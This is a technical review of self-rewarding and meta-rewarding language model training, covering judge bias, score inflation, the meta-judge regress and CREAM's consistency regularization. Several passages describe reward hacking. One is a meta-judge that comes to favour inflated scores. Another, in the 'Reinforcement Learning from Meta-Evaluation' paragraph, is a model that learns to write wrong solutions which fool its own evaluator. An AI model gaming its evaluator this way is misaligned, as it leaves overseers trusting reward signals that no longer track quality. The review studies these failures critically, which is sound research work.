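The researchers cite the 12.34-point lead at iteration 2 as evidence that judge training worked. But the starting model already agreed with GPT-4 73.51% of the time, and after both iterations of judge training the figure was slightly lower. The lead opened because the control got much worse. Both judges then improved in iterations 3 and 4, when neither run trained on judgment pairs, and the control nearly caught up. Counting ties as half an agreement shrinks the lead to 6.68 points at iteration 2 and 0.06 at iteration 4. (The two ways of counting together imply that about half of all comparisons were ties.)

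One plausible reading is that the judgment pairs protected the judge from damage caused by early training on answers. That would be useful, but the meta-judge's verdicts need not be the cause, since any training on judgments might preserve the model's ability to judge. The paper does not report a run with the same judgment pairs but with the preferred judgment in each pair chosen at random, which could have separated the two explanations.

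In both tests, the answers came from the unchanged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the results cannot show whether later policies had learned to exploit the judge. GPT-4, with instructions adapted from AlpacaEval, was the standard for both the judge and the benchmark, so a judge that moved towards GPT-4's preferences could raise both figures without judging better.

Better judging also may not lead to a better policy. *S3Gym* (2026) tests language-model agents that score their own moves in games, where the game supplies the true reward. Agreement between an agent's scores and the true rewards correlated weakly and negatively with the agent's later improvement ($r = -0.23$). Game-playing agents learn differently from a model trained with DPO, but the result is a reason not to treat a rising win rate as proof of a better judge.

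### Agreement with human annotators

The only comparison with human judgments used 580 answers to 190 prompts from Open Assistant, all written and ranked by humans. The table shows how often each judge ordered two answers as the annotators did, with ties counted as half. It also gives the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

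| Judge | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, meta-rewarding | Correlation, self-rewarding | Correlation, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.20% | 63.20% | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| M1 | 63.04% | 57.73% | 0.298 | 0.210 |
| M2 | 64.14% | 66.64% | 0.347 | 0.382 |
| M3 | 60.23% | 63.35% | 0.251 | 0.329 |
| M4 | 61.48% | 62.96% | 0.283 | 0.326 |

The first round of judge training lowered the judge's agreement with people by 5.5 points. The second raised it by 8.9, to the highest value in the table, but by iteration 4 it had returned to its starting value. With about three answers per prompt, the test has roughly 600 pairs, so each percentage has a margin of error of around four points. Chance would not easily produce a rise as large as the one from M1 to M2, but it could easily produce M2's leads of 3.4 points over the starting model and 2.5 over the control.

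The preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* acknowledges that the improvement did not last. The researchers think this was probably because the judge trained on the model's own answers, which differed more and more from the human-written answers in the test. The other results fit this explanation. Between iterations 2 and 4, both judges agreed more often with GPT-4 about the model-written answers and less often with people about the human-written ones.

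The schedule may also have contributed, because the decline began when training on judgment pairs stopped. But the control declined by a similar amount without ever training on such pairs, so stopping them cannot be the whole cause. The judge may also have moved towards GPT-4's preferences and away from people's. Ruling this out would require human rankings of the model's own answers, which the researchers did not have.

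The peer-reviewed version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, published in November 2025, contains the same figures as the preprint. It still describes a notable increase in correlation with human judgment, but it omits the remark that the increase faded and the limitation that the judge improved little on answers from other sources.

### How the meta-judge came to favour high scores

The meta-judge's biases, which led the researchers to stop training the judge, grew sharply between the first two iterations:

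| Meta-judge's choice | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the judgment with the higher score | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| Prefers the judgment shown first, all pairs | 43.92% | 68.11% |
| Prefers the judgment shown first, equal scores | 47.79% | 87.75% |
| Prefers the judgment shown first, different scores | 41.12% | 56.18% |

In the second iteration, the meta-judge almost always chose the judgment that gave the higher score. When both gave the same score, it chose the first one 87.75% of the time. If that figure covers both orders of every pair, the verdict must have changed with the order for at least three quarters of these pairs, and so favoured neither judgment. The meta-judge was supposed to compare the reasoning in the two judgments, but by this point it was close to ranking them by score.

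Favoring high scores can be right, since a judge that is too strict should learn to be more generous. But a meta-judge that selected for accuracy would sometimes choose the lower score, and this one did so in only 2.32% of cases.

The shared weights help explain how the bias grew so quickly. In the first iteration, when two judgments gave different scores, the more generous one won about 63% of comparisons. The final ranking can magnify this bias because it pools up to 20 comparisons for each judgment. The chosen judgment therefore tended to be the more generous one, and DPO made generous judgments more likely. Because the judge and meta-judge share weights, the same update also changed the meta-judge. Training a model to write generous judgments may also make it favor them when comparing judgments. In the second iteration the more generous judgment won about 97.7% of these comparisons, so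 the judge was almost always trained to give higher scores. The experiments don't test this effect on the meta-judge separately, but the timing is consistent with it, since only one round of training separates the two percentages.

Nothing inside the training loop could correct this inflation, because the meta-judge alone determined which judgments counted as accurate, and it favored the inflated scores. The researchers saw the judge's mean score rise from 4.1 to above 4.7 only because they ran a separate test on fixed answers.

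The judge had begun to award scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric asks for whole numbers. In the preprint, the researchers partly defend this change, arguing that the scores, though high, offer finer gradations and so help to separate answers of different quality. This could be right, since a judge that used to give three answers 3, 4 and 5 and now gives them 4.6, 4.75 and 4.9 still ranks them the same way. But it separates them as reliably as before only if the random variation between repeated judgments shrank along with the differences between answers, and the researchers do not report whether it did. Elsewhere in the preprint, they write that the drift towards high scores sped up saturation and made the judge less able to discriminate. The peer-reviewed version keeps the observation about fractional scores but drops the claim that they help.

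A short proof in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which a judge gives the same score to every output in a group. The reward combines the judge's score for a piece of reasoning with the probability that the reasoning leads to a successful result. The training method, GRPO, compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same problem. If the judge's scores are identical, they don't affect the ranking, which then depends only on the probability of success. Nearly constant scores have almost the same result. Saturation is less safe in Meta-Rewarding, because a judge that gives nearly every answer 4.8 still supplies preference pairs, and chance decides more of the labels.

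### Who judges the meta-judge?

Meta-Rewarding adds a check on the judge, but nothing checks the meta-judge. A third level that compared the meta-judge's verdicts would need a fourth, and so on. This regress is harmless if the levels make different mistakes. If the judge usually overrates long answers but the meta-judge doesn't, the meta-judge will prefer the few judgments without that bias, and training will reduce it. If both overrate long answers, the meta-judge will reject the better judgments, and training will make the bias worse. The second case is more likely because the same network is both judge and meta-judge.

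The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* similarly concludes that, across the field, stacking language models as judges of one another has limited value, because they share biases and mostly test consistency rather than truth. It summarises a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which using different models helped only a little. Meta-judges that combined verdicts from several models were about as consistent under bias tests as a single judge, with a modest improvement in position bias. Adding an unbiased judge to the panel had little effect unless the meta-judge could recognise it and give it more weight.

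The best reply to the regress is that comparing two judgments may be easier than writing one. The meta-judge compares two lines of reasoning and can detect that one overlooked an error. If each level has an easier task than the one below, a model could improve its judging without being a perfect meta-judge. Testing this would require people to choose the more accurate of two judgments, so that the meta-judge's accuracy could be measured. The Meta-Rewarding experiments measured the meta-judge's biases but not its accuracy, and those biases suggest that any advantage was mostly gone after one round.

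An outside standard stops the regress in principle, but a small one can fail in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers revised the prompt of a code-quality judge over six rounds and tested it on 54 software repositories that experts had labelled. The tuning fitted a subset of 10 cases rather than human judgment in general, which the paper calls "the same phenomenon one level up". Stricter score definitions, caps for known defects and added checks on the reasoning all failed to raise agreement with the experts past a ceiling. In the sixth round, the developers made the judge write its rationale before its score, and exact matches with the experts rose by five repositories, or 9.3 percentage points, to 51.85%.

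### Replications and successors

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the full Meta-Rewarding experiment. The closest is a 2024 study by Trivedi and colleagues, also summarised in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. They trained a judge on labelled evaluations, then ran DPO on pairs of its own judgments. They built these pairs by comparing scores with the correct ones, by majority vote, and with a meta-judge like Meta-Rewarding's. The trained judges beat the original, and evaluators preferred their written reasons 62% of the time. However, these judges began with labelled data, and the study did not test a loop in which the judge also trains a policy. It is therefore stronger evidence for training on pairs of judgments than for using an unchecked meta-judge.

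Later work has mostly replaced the meta-judge instead of training it. *SERL* (2025) has a model repeatedly compare pairs of its own answers and combines the verdicts into a ranking. The policy's reward for an answer is the share of comparisons that answer wins, and the judge's reward for a verdict is how well it agrees with the overall ranking. This removes the meta-judge's bias toward high scores, since the verdicts contain no scores. But it rewards any bias the verdicts share, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would agree perfectly with its own ranking.

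*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) trains a question writer, a solver and a judge together. Part of the judge's reward is for format: 1 for exactly one readable score, 0.5 for more than one and 0 for none. A program must extract the scores, so this reward keeps the automated loop running, but a readable score can still be wrong.

Another approach corrects the verdicts without changing the model's weights. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes a second pass in which the judge checks its first verdict for possible bias and then reconsiders. The same step could follow a meta-judge's verdict. However, the model is again checking its own work, so it can only remove biases that it detects when asked.

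The clearest evidence that a model can exploit an evaluator without labels comes from long training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earns reward when an evaluator gives favourable answers to questions about its solution. When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy on reasoning problems first rose and levelled off. But when training continued far past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Meta-Rewarding ran for only four iterations, on prompts with no correct answers to compare against, so its experiments could have missed a similar failure.

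*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) also suggests that a small amount of outside evidence can help a lot. Its method periodically retrains a model to score its own answers as an outside judge would, leaving the answers unchanged, and uses about 160 distinct examples in total.

The most developed attempt to improve a judge without new labels comes from Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*. They accept that a judge cannot safely learn from its own scores, and look for pairs of answers whose order is predictable from how the model produced them. One model, the challenger, learns to write difficult tasks, and another, the solver, learns to answer them. The judge then trains on two kinds of pairs:

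- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the solver's direct answer, because the subtasks are easier.

The researchers checked these labels by having Claude Opus 4.8 judge the pairs in both orders. For the first kind, its judgments matched 87.9% of the labels at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. For the second kind, they matched 21.1% in the first iteration, fewer than half in each of the first three, and 70% to 80% later. Labels meant to be correct by construction can therefore be mostly wrong when the solver is too weak to handle the subtasks.

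Even so, the judge training seems to have helped. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the full method averaged 54.38 on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 20.81 on three open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, the averages were 52.72 and 16.37. The two versions stayed close for three iterations, then the frozen-judge version levelled off while the full method kept improving up to the tenth. Training with the frozen judge still produced about 80% of the full method's improvement on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The researchers used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

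Chu and colleagues avoid the feedback that distorted the meta-judge, but they change two things at once. Their labels don't depend on the judge's verdicts, and their judge is a separate network, so training the policy doesn't alter it. That judge is an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model that had learned from preference data before the experiment. They leave to future work whether a language model can train its own prompted judge this way, with one set of weights for every role.

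## How does consistency regularization decide which judgments to trust?

Consistency regularization limits how much the model learns from its own judgments, but doesn't try to improve the judge as meta-rewarding does. The main example is CREAM (Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model), which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2024. It addresses the problem that a self-judging model has to choose between answers even when they are similar in quality. CREAM uses the model from the previous iteration as a second judge, which ranks the same answers. The more the two rankings disagree, the less confidence CREAM assigns to the labels used to train the new model.

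### The algorithm

The researchers began with a Llama model (M0) and fine-tuned it on about 3,400 human-annotated examples to get M1. Each later iteration uses roughly 9,600 prompts, without any labels, and runs as follows:

1. The current model samples five answers to each prompt.
2. It ranks them by implicit reward, with M0 as the reference model.
3. The previous model ranks the same five answers in the same way.
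4. A program measures how well the two rankings agree and averages the result over all prompts. This average is the consistency rate, $C$.
5. The answer that the current model ranks first becomes the chosen one, and the answer it ranks last becomes the rejected one.
6. The model trains on every pair with two DPO losses. One uses the label as it stands and has weight $C$. The other uses the reversed label and has weight $1-C$.

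The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. Five answers form ten pairs, and for each pair the two judges either agree or disagree about which answer is better. For prompt $j$,

$$\tau_j = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C_j = \frac{1+\tau_j}{2}.$$

Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and the second formula rescales it to between 0 and 1. If there are no ties, $C_j$ is the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order.

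The first iteration needs a different score because the previous model is M0 itself, so its implicit reward relative to M0 is zero for every answer. The public code from Wang and colleagues instead ranks the answers by the likelihood M0 assigns them, without a reference model. Each extra word lowers the likelihood of the whole answer, so this ranking tends to favour short answers. The implicit reward has no such built-in tendency because it is based on a ratio of two likelihoods. Some of the disagreement in the first iteration may therefore come from the difference between the two scores rather than from how close the answers are in quality.

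### A worked example

Suppose the current model ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and the previous model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings differ on the order of A and B and of D and E, and they match on the other eight pairs. Tau is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$, and the consistency rate for this prompt is $(1+0.6)/2 = 0.8$.

The chosen answer is A and the rejected one is E. If 0.8 is also the average over all prompts, the loss for this pair is 0.8 times the DPO loss for preferring A to E, plus 0.2 times the DPO loss for preferring E to A.

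To see what this does, let $m$ be the reward margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training. The model's preference probability, the probability it gives to the chosen answer being better, is $P = \sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$, the DPO loss for the reversed label is $-\log(1-P)$, and the combined loss is

$$\ell(m) = -C\log P - (1-C)\log(1-P).$$

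This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier, with a target of $C$ instead of the 1 used in ordinary DPO. Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing because it replaces a fully certain label with a softer one.

The derivative of $\log P$ with respect to $m$ is $1-P$, and the derivative of $\log(1-P)$ is $-P$. Therefore

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -C(1-P) + (1-C)P = P - C.$$

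Training widens the margin while $P$ is below $C$ and narrows it when $P$ is above $C$. The gradient vanishes at $P = C$, where the margin is

$$m^{*} = \ln\frac{C}{1-C}.$$

For $C = 0.8$ the target margin is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so the difference between the two log-ratios has to reach 13.9. The odds of A against E must therefore be about a million times what they were under the reference model. This takes only a small change per word, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Raising the probability of each word in a 200-word answer by about 7% would be enough.

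The loss controls only the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so it does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. The researchers note that DPO-style training often makes both answers less likely while widening the margin.

### Why a smaller weight would not do the same

A simpler way to express doubt would be to multiply the ordinary DPO loss by 0.8 and leave out the reversed label. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin upwards (the negative of its derivative) at three points in training:

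| Margin | Preference probability | Ordinary DPO | DPO times 0.8 | CREAM with $C = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.15 |

The weighted loss raises the model's confidence in a label more slowly, but it has no finite target, so with enough training the model still becomes certain of a label that the judges disputed. CREAM's loss is lowest at 80% confidence, so training lowers the model's confidence if it rises above that.

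The CREAM paper likens the weighted loss to ordinary DPO with a lower learning rate. In practice the effect may be even smaller, because the experiments used AdamW. This optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying every loss by the same constant.

CREAM also differs from the RLHF penalty for moving away from the reference model. The researchers considered that penalty too conservative for a loop meant to keep improving the model, and CREAM instead limits how sure the model can become that one answer is better than another.

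### One rate for every pair

In the worked example, both judges ranked A above E, the only pair used to train the model. The rate still fell to 0.8 because they disagreed about the order of two pairs of neighbouring answers. Kendall's tau measures agreement across the whole ranking, but training uses only the top and bottom answers, which two judges whose rankings are at all similar are least likely to order differently. The rate can therefore understate how well the judges agree about the training pairs.

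The researchers also tried Spearman's correlation, which compares the positions of the answers and would be 0.8 for the same two rankings. Another measure they tried, TopOrder, is stricter and checks whether the judges chose the same best answer and the same worst answer. Here the judges agreed on neither, so it would be 0.

Averaging the agreement rate across prompts is a larger problem. Suppose the judges disagree on eight of ten pairs for a second prompt, giving it a rate of 0.2. The average for the two prompts is 0.5, so the target margin is zero for both. The model would learn to treat A and E as equally good, although the judges mostly agreed about the first prompt.

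On an ICLR conference poster, Wang and colleagues say that CREAM prevents the model from learning from pairs with low consistency. The default algorithm cannot do this, because it applies the same rate to every pair and so sets a single level of trust for all the verdicts in an iteration. Their code also offers a version that gives each prompt its own rate, which fits the description better. A third version uses ordinary DPO for prompts above a chosen threshold and the smoothed loss for the rest.

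Averaging the rate across prompts makes statistical sense because a single prompt's rate is very noisy. With five answers, it can only move in steps of 0.1. Two random rankings have a rate of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a single prompt could easily reach 0.7 by luck. Over 9,600 prompts, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.002. The researchers also regard the rate as a measure of the model's uncertainty rather than a property of particular answers. This justification differs from the one about near-ties, which are properties of particular pairs.

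### What the convergence theorem covers

The paper proves that the basic loop, in which the model alternates between labelling pairs and training on them, converges. The model first picks the labels that give the lowest loss under its current weights, then finds the weights that give the lowest loss for those labels. Neither step can raise the loss, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must settle at some value.

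The theorem does not show that the labels are correct. The loss also falls for a model that always ranks the longer answer higher and does so with more certainty in every iteration. The proof also assumes that successive steps minimise the same function. In practice, each iteration draws new answers to new prompts, so the losses of two iterations are averages over different data, and a decrease in one may not carry over to the next.

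### Where the theorem and the algorithm disagree

The researchers derive the mixed loss from a regularization term that penalises the model for preferring either answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\log P - \log(1-P)$$

This is smallest at $P = 0.5$, when the model is undecided. Adding $\lambda$ times this term to the DPO loss gives

$$-\log P + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -(1+\lambda)\log P - \lambda\log(1-P).$$

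The two weights sum to $1+2\lambda$. Dividing by that sum gives the same mixed loss as before, with

$$C_\lambda = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the weight is 1, which gives ordinary DPO. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight approaches one half but never falls below it, because a penalty for having a preference can weaken the label but can't reverse it.

The algorithm uses a different weight. The paper sets $\lambda$ from the share of pairs on which the judges disagree, and then replaces $C_\lambda$ with $1-\lambda$, which is the consistency rate. The two are close when $\lambda$ is small, but not otherwise:

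| Share of pairs in dispute ($\lambda$) | Weight in the theorem | Target margin | Weight in the algorithm | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.39 | −0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0 | no finite value |

When the judges disagree on more than half of the pairs, the algorithm's target margin is negative. The reversed label then has the larger weight, and training pushes the model towards the answer that its own judge ranked last.

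This can happen in practice, since the paper gives an initial consistency rate of 0.39. The researchers call that rate acceptable and argue that a rate near zero is very unlikely. But the direction of training changes at 0.5, and at 0.39 the reversed labels have 61% of the weight. $P$ starts at 0.5 if the reference is the current model, and above 0.5 if it is M0, because the current model has already ranked the chosen answer higher relative to M0. In both cases $P$ is above 0.39, so the first updates favour the lower-ranked answer.

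If the answers were nearly tied, the two judges would agree about half the time by chance. A dataset-wide rate well below one half means that the judges systematically prefer different things, not that the answers are nearly tied, and it doesn't show which judge is right. In the first iteration, the other judge is M0's plain likelihood, so reversing the labels moves the model towards that judge's ranking. Using the theorem's own weight, or keeping $C$ at or above 0.5, would avoid the reversal.

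The paper's definition of $\lambda$ has a separate error that could mislead anyone implementing the method from the formulas. Equation 3.8 multiplies two indicators, each equal to 1 when a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, so it measures how often the judges agree. But Lemma 3.4, which relates $\lambda$ to Kendall's tau by $\mathbb{E}[\tau] = 1 - 2\lambda$, requires $\lambda$ to be the share of pairs on which they disagree. If $\lambda$ measured agreement, two identical rankings would give $\lambda = 1$ and a consistency rate of 0, and every label would be reversed. One of the two preference signs in Equation 3.8 should point the other way. The text also gives $C_\lambda$ as 0 when $\lambda$ is 0, although the formula gives 1. Neither mistake affects the algorithm, which calculates the consistency rate directly from tau.

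### Consistency is not correctness

The main objection to CREAM is that two judges can agree and both be wrong. If the current and previous models both overrate long answers, they will rank answers in much the same order, and the consistency rate will be close to 1. At $C = 0.99$ the target margin is 4.6, more than three times the target in the worked example. CREAM is still no more confident than ordinary DPO, but it offers almost no protection from the bias.

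Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose two judges order 80% of pairs the same way. Exactly one of them is right on each of the remaining pairs, but on the 80% they could both be right every time or wrong every time, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Agreement is better evidence when the judges make independent mistakes, but successive versions of one model tend to share their mistakes. The current model has just trained on the previous model's verdicts, so a high agreement rate may show only that it learned those verdicts. The CREAM paper uses this dependence to explain why the rate is unlikely to be near zero, but the dependence also makes a rate near one less informative.

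The best accuracy the researchers measured was about 70% of pairs ordered correctly. Two judges with that accuracy would agree on only 58% of pairs if their errors were independent ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), but the later consistency rates were above 80%. If accuracy was similar on the training answers, successive judges must have shared many of their mistakes.

The loss nevertheless treats the consistency rate as the probability that a label is correct. This is justified only if the rate is calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) explains that about 80% of the responses a calibrated judge scores at 0.8 should be correct, even as the policy changes. A consistency rate of 0.8 means only that two judges ordered 80% of pairs the same way. Checking whether the rate also approximates accuracy would require correct labels, which a self-rewarding loop does not have.

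The theory of learning from noisy labels has a similar requirement. *Provably Robust DPO* assumes that each label has a fixed probability $\epsilon$ of being flipped at random. For a simplified class of policies, and with an adjusted loss, it proves that the trained policy's shortfall from the best one is of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ is the number of pairs. The guarantee applies only when $\epsilon$ is below one half. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the first factor is 1.7, at 0.4 it is 5, and it grows without limit as the labels approach coin flips. However, $\epsilon$ measures errors relative to the true preference, while $1-C$ measures disagreement between two judges. A self-judge's errors are also not random flips if they all lean towards the same kind of answer.

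CREAM uses inconsistent verdicts to identify answers of nearly equal quality. Wang and colleagues reason that even ideal reward scores for two such answers would be very close, so different reward models will often rank them differently. As training continues, random variation keeps changing the verdict on such a pair, while the verdict on a clearly unequal pair should settle. Lowering confidence in the changing verdicts therefore removes noise that ordinary DPO would treat as certain.

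*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) contains evidence that inconsistent verdicts are a useful sign that two arguments are close, although it measures consistency differently from consistency regularization, by asking one judge about the same pair in both orders. The study compared the verdicts of Gemma-4 models with human judgments about the quality of moral arguments. The 31-billion-parameter judge's verdicts flipped with the order for 16.6% of the pairs that people considered nearly tied, and for 2.6% of the pairs on which human preference was strongest.

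The same study also supports the objection. The 4-billion-parameter judge failed to give a stable verdict on 33.5% of pairs, compared with 10.7% for the larger judge. But the larger judge's stable verdicts were not much more accurate, so greater size had mainly improved consistency. The smaller judge shared its weights with a policy that trained on its verdicts. On pairs it could resolve both before and after this training, it picked the option humans preferred about 82% of the time in each case, which means nearly one in five of these stable verdicts was wrong by the human standard.

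CREAM's loss treats agreement between judges as a reason to trust a label, but these results fit only the narrower claim that frequent disagreement is a reason to doubt one. A shared bias can even hide the near-ties that CREAM is meant to find. If two answers are equally good but one is longer, judges that both favour length will agree on the longer one every time.

Later work uses consistency directly as a reward. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge that writes critiques, and rewards it for consistent answers and consistent critiques once its output has the required format. The paper reports better results than the methods it compared, without human-annotated training data, so consistency can evidently be a useful training signal. But a judge rewarded for consistency can also earn that reward by repeating the same mistake. This incentive is weaker in CREAM, which calculates its consistency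 rate before each training step and does not reward the model for raising it.

CREAM's derivation allows any baseline reward model to serve as the second judge. CREAM uses the previous model because a self-rewarding loop normally has no outside judge. A separately trained judge would be less likely to share the model's errors, so its agreement would be stronger evidence that a label is correct.

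## What did consistency regularization change in experiments?

Wang and colleagues compared CREAM with a control that differs only in its loss. It labels preference pairs the same way but trains on them with ordinary DPO, without CREAM's reversed labels. Both runs start from the same M1, so the comparison isolates the method's effect better than the Meta-Rewarding experiments did.

Most experiments used Llama-3 and Llama-2 models with about 7 billion parameters, and one used a Llama-2 model with 13 billion. The 21,000 unlabelled prompts came partly from Open Assistant and partly from the training splits of five question sets: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), SIQA (social situations) and GSM8K (arithmetic). The accuracy results come from the test splits of the same five sets.

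Accuracy on questions with known answers is harder to inflate than a win rate, because no second language model judges the answers. However, the models were trained on similar questions, so part of any gain may come from familiarity with the format. There is less evidence about the open-ended requests that Yuan and colleagues designed the loop to handle. In one comparison on such requests, using Llama-3 with GPT-4o as the judge, CREAM beat the control at the same iteration.

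### Gains and prevented losses

The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks, and how far each method moved from M1.

| Model | M1 | Iteration | Control | CREAM | Control's change | CREAM's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.24 | M3 | 80.71 | 83.37 | +0.47 | +3.13 |
| Llama-3 | 80.24 | M6 | 68.59 | 82.73 | −11.65 | +2.49 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 49.35 | M3 | 40.08 | 50.51 | −9.27 | +1.16 |
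| Llama-2, 13B | 55.41 | M3 | 49.33 | 57.46 | −6.08 | +2.05 |
| Llama-3 without chat training | 34.52 | M3 | 35.55 | 42.67 | +1.03 | +8.15 |

CREAM's main effect in these runs was to keep the model from getting worse. At M6, its accuracy on Llama-3 is 14.14 points higher than the control's, and 11.65 of those points are accuracy that the control lost. On the smaller Llama-2, the control's loss accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap.

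The gains over M1 are smaller and less certain. The paper's accuracy tables have no error bars. If the test sets are the usual sizes (500 to about 2,400 questions) and the results are independent, the margin of error for the difference between two five-task averages is about 1.3 points for Llama-3 and 1.8 for Llama-2. The Llama-3 gain clearly exceeds its margin, but the 7B Llama-2 gain does not. More than half of the 13B model's gain comes from OpenBookQA, the smallest of the five test sets.

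CREAM's improvement also stopped after M4, when its average on Llama-3 peaked at 83.65. The average then fell by almost a point over the next two iterations. The control peaked at M2 and fell faster each time, from 79.32 at M4 to 75.55 at M5 and 68.59 at M6. Each round used about 9,600 prompts, so five rounds needed more than twice the 21,000 available. The longer runs therefore probably reused prompts, which may have sped up the decline.

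The control's accuracy fell on all five tasks, most of all on GSM8K, where it dropped from 78.39 at M1 to 59.29 at M6. The other four tasks each lost between 8 and 11 points. This may be exploitation, in which the model gives its answers higher rewards as they get worse, but the paper does not report those rewards alongside the accuracy. Some of the fall may also come from formatting failures, since exact-match scoring marks a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong form.

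Formatting probably also matters in the last row of the table. That model had no chat training before the researchers fine-tuned it on their small seed set. At M1 it solved 51% of the GSM8K problems but only 31% of the ARC-Easy questions, barely better than guessing among four options. A model that can do the arithmetic should manage easy science questions, so it probably struggled with the multiple-choice format. Part of CREAM's 8-point gain may therefore come from learning to answer in that format.

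### The consistency rates during training

The paper lists the rate for each round of the six-iteration run on Llama-3. The reversed label gets the remaining weight, and the target margin is the margin at which the gradient of the loss is zero.

| Round | Consistency rate | Weight of reversed label | Target margin | CREAM's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M2 | 0.39 | 61% | −0.45 | 81.72 |
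| M2 to M3 | 0.92 | 8% | 2.44 | 83.37 |
| M3 to M4 | 0.87 | 13% | 1.90 | 83.65 |
| M4 to M5 | 0.89 | 11% | 2.09 | 83.08 |
| M5 to M6 | 0.81 | 19% | 1.45 | 82.73 |

Only the first round favoured the answers that the model had ranked last. From the second round on, the loss was close to ordinary DPO. When the model is undecided about a pair, CREAM at a rate of 0.92 pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.42, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DPO. The regularizer has little effect until the model's confidence in a label approaches the rate.

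A second table in the paper, which compares the rankings of successive models, gives CREAM a rate of 0.73 for "M2 vs M1", while the training table gives 0.39 for "M1 - M2". The two rates must come from different pairs of models. Wang and colleagues explain in the instructions for their public code that the rate for training M1 into M2 comes from the rankings of M1 and M0, so the 0.39 is a training weight calculated before M2 existed. The 0.73 must involve M2 itself, because the second table gives the control 0.39 in the same row. Both methods share M0 and M1, so comparing those two models would have given both methods the same rate.

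That explanation leaves one discrepancy. If 0.73 measures agreement between M2 and M1, it should also be the weight for training M2 into M3, but the training table lists 0.92. The second table also lists 0.92, but one row lower, under "M3 vs M2". Either one table's labels are off by a step or the two tables used different answers, and the paper does not make clear which. With a weight of 0.73, the regularizer would have been noticeably stronger in the second round, with a target margin of 0.99.

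The rates make it harder to explain why CREAM worked. The control lost most of its accuracy after M3, in rounds when CREAM's loss gave ordinary labels 81% to 89% of the weight. A little smoothing may be enough, because it caps the model's confidence, which ordinary DPO does not. Or the first round may have made the difference. The two labels nearly cancelled in that round, so CREAM's M2 may have stayed close to M1 and begun the later rounds in better condition than the control's M2. Using CREAM only in the first round and only in the later rounds, in separate experiments, would distinguish these explanations, but the paper has no such runs.

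The second explanation would also account for the high agreement rates that followed. Two models that differ little will rank answers similarly, whether or not the rankings are right. The control's successive models changed more and agreed on only 39% and 46% of pairs, below chance. That low agreement weakens the researchers' argument that consecutive models must behave alike because one trains on the other's labels.

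Even in the row with a rate of 0.92, the two models picked the same best answer and the same worst answer for only 59% of prompts. For the other 41%, the earlier model would have supplied a different preference pair, so the training data is less stable than the 0.92 rate makes it sound.

### Would a simpler remedy have worked as well?

The researchers tried several alternatives on Llama-3, all of them for two rounds of preference training:

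| Training method | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding (control) | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| DPO loss multiplied by 0.5 | 80.62 | 81.10 |
| DPO loss multiplied by 0.25 | 81.29 | 81.32 |
| Three judges, lowest reward counts | 80.66 | 80.98 |
| Three judges, average reward counts | 81.49 | 81.34 |
| CREAM, separate rate for each prompt | 81.16 | 82.24 |
| CREAM, Spearman correlation as the rate | 80.63 | 82.14 |
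| CREAM, TopOrder as the rate | 80.97 | 81.41 |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Labels from an outside judge | 83.09 | 82.12 |

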